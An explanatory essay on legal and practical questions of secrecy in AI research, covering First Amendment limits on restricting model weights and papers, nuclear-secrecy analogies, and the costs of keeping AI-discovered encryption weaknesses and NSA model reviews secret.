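Mark and Scher think the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers the algorithms behind an AI model but not the weights, though the courts have not settled the question. In the Bernstein encryption case, the appeals court protected source code but did not extend this to object code, which only gives instructions to a machine. Weights look more like object code, since nobody can read them as an explanation of anything.

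Research papers have much stronger protection, at least when they come from universities. A law that stopped scientists from publishing them would be a classic prior restraint, a ban imposed before anyone has spoken. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government has to show that publication would pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

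A working method for breaking the encryption that banks use might meet this test. A paper on how to train models more cheaply almost certainly would not, because it could harm people only after someone else had trained a new model and misused it. Yet a government trying to stop rivals from catching up would mainly need to hide papers like the one on training. The Constitution would probably allow a narrow law against publishing specific dangerous findings, but that law would do little to preserve America's lead.

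The scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium probably explains much of the limited spread of nuclear weapons, which supporters of a broad law can credit to the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher note that only nine states have these weapons, and that there are no widely publicised reports of anyone else possessing one. They also compare advanced chips to enriched uranium and plutonium, and new algorithms to nuclear science. If that comparison is right, it is an argument for controlling chips first.

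A broad law would also be difficult to write. The Atomic Energy Act covered a fairly distinct subject, whereas hospitals and translators use the same basic AI methods as weapons designers. Researchers around the world have already published many of these methods. If new methods were secret from creation, a student could break the law by emailing an idea to a friend without knowing it was important.

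Mark and Scher think the government could more easily defend a licensing system, in which companies need approval before they release a model. Courts accept some restraints of this kind if applicants get clear standards and fair procedures. The government would also be controlling the finished model, which is easier to define than an idea. Congress would still have to pass a law, though, and the agencies might write their rules too slowly to keep up with the technology.

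### What secrecy costs

Open and secret research can be compared here because, in the week of the encryption warning, Anthropic had just published separate work on lattice cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. It showed the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them. According to Matishak and Martin, Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for present systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some of these methods. Because the work was public, other experts could read it, and many objected to how Anthropic had presented it.

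Nobody outside a small circle could do the same for the secret discoveries. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery, but people had to take his word for it. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) describes specialists trying to reassure businesses without knowing what the companies had found. The agencies want everyone to move to new standards, some of which rely on lattices, but a bank cannot weigh the possible problem it has read about in the new methods against the secret one in the old methods.

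Secrecy can also keep facts from the people responsible for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening the safeguards that prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks on encryption. The engineers who build those safeguards need some idea of what such an attack looks like. If only a small team coordinating with the NSA has that knowledge, the engineers may block too little, or block so much that honest cryptographers cannot use the models. The Army made a similar mistake when it kept facts from the chemists at Oak Ridge. A company can reduce this risk by putting a safety engineer on the secret team, though outside critics still won't be able to check the work.

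*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that secrecy may make AI more dangerous by making systems more opaque. Outside researchers find faults that a developer has missed or would rather ignore, but they can do little without access to the model or details of its training. The paper also gives a safety argument for secrecy. A company with a large lead can afford to slow down and test its models, and spies reduce that lead. Whether secrecy helps therefore depends partly on whether the leading company would spend the extra time on safety, which secrecy would make hard for outsiders to verify.

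Legislators and the public also lose much of their ability to object. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people knew and sometimes slows them down, which he compares to a secret regulatory regime. He is not sure why the administration hides this, and he thinks it handled the encryption problem sensibly. He may be right about that case, but the public cannot tell whether officials rejected the other models because they were dangerous, because the tests were wrong or because the company was out of favour. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes the last possibility plausible.

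Congress could receive the reasons in classified briefings, which would be much better than nothing, but members would have trouble checking what officials told them because they could not ask independent experts. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the leaders of the Manhattan Project cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about stopping spies. Officials with a secret AI programme would also be tempted to use secrecy to avoid oversight.

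People who know about a dangerous capability first also gain power over everyone else. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks foreign codes, so it could benefit from a hidden weakness in common encryption. In this case, to its credit, the agency warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, but a less scrupulous agency could have used the weakness for as long as it lasted. The companies' own staff could also have abused it, for instance by betting against cryptocurrencies before the announcement.

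Anthropic and OpenAI revealed the problem and the remedy but not the method, which seems right for now. A full description of the weaknesses would have helped criminals and foreign governments immediately, while organisations would need years to replace their encryption. But the companies could have committed to publishing the details later, or arranged for independent cryptographers to examine them in private, as Anthropic did with its work on lattices.

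The companies also defend continuing the research, arguing that adversaries will make similar discoveries whether or not American labs slow down. The NSA worries that a thief could get those discoveries sooner from the labs. Both can be true, so it matters how quickly defenders can use the warning. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027. Federal agencies have until 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems, and until 2035 for the rest. If rivals needed ten months from December 2026 to find the same weaknesses, they would have them by October 2027. Upgrades also cannot protect the encrypted messages that spies are already storing to read later.
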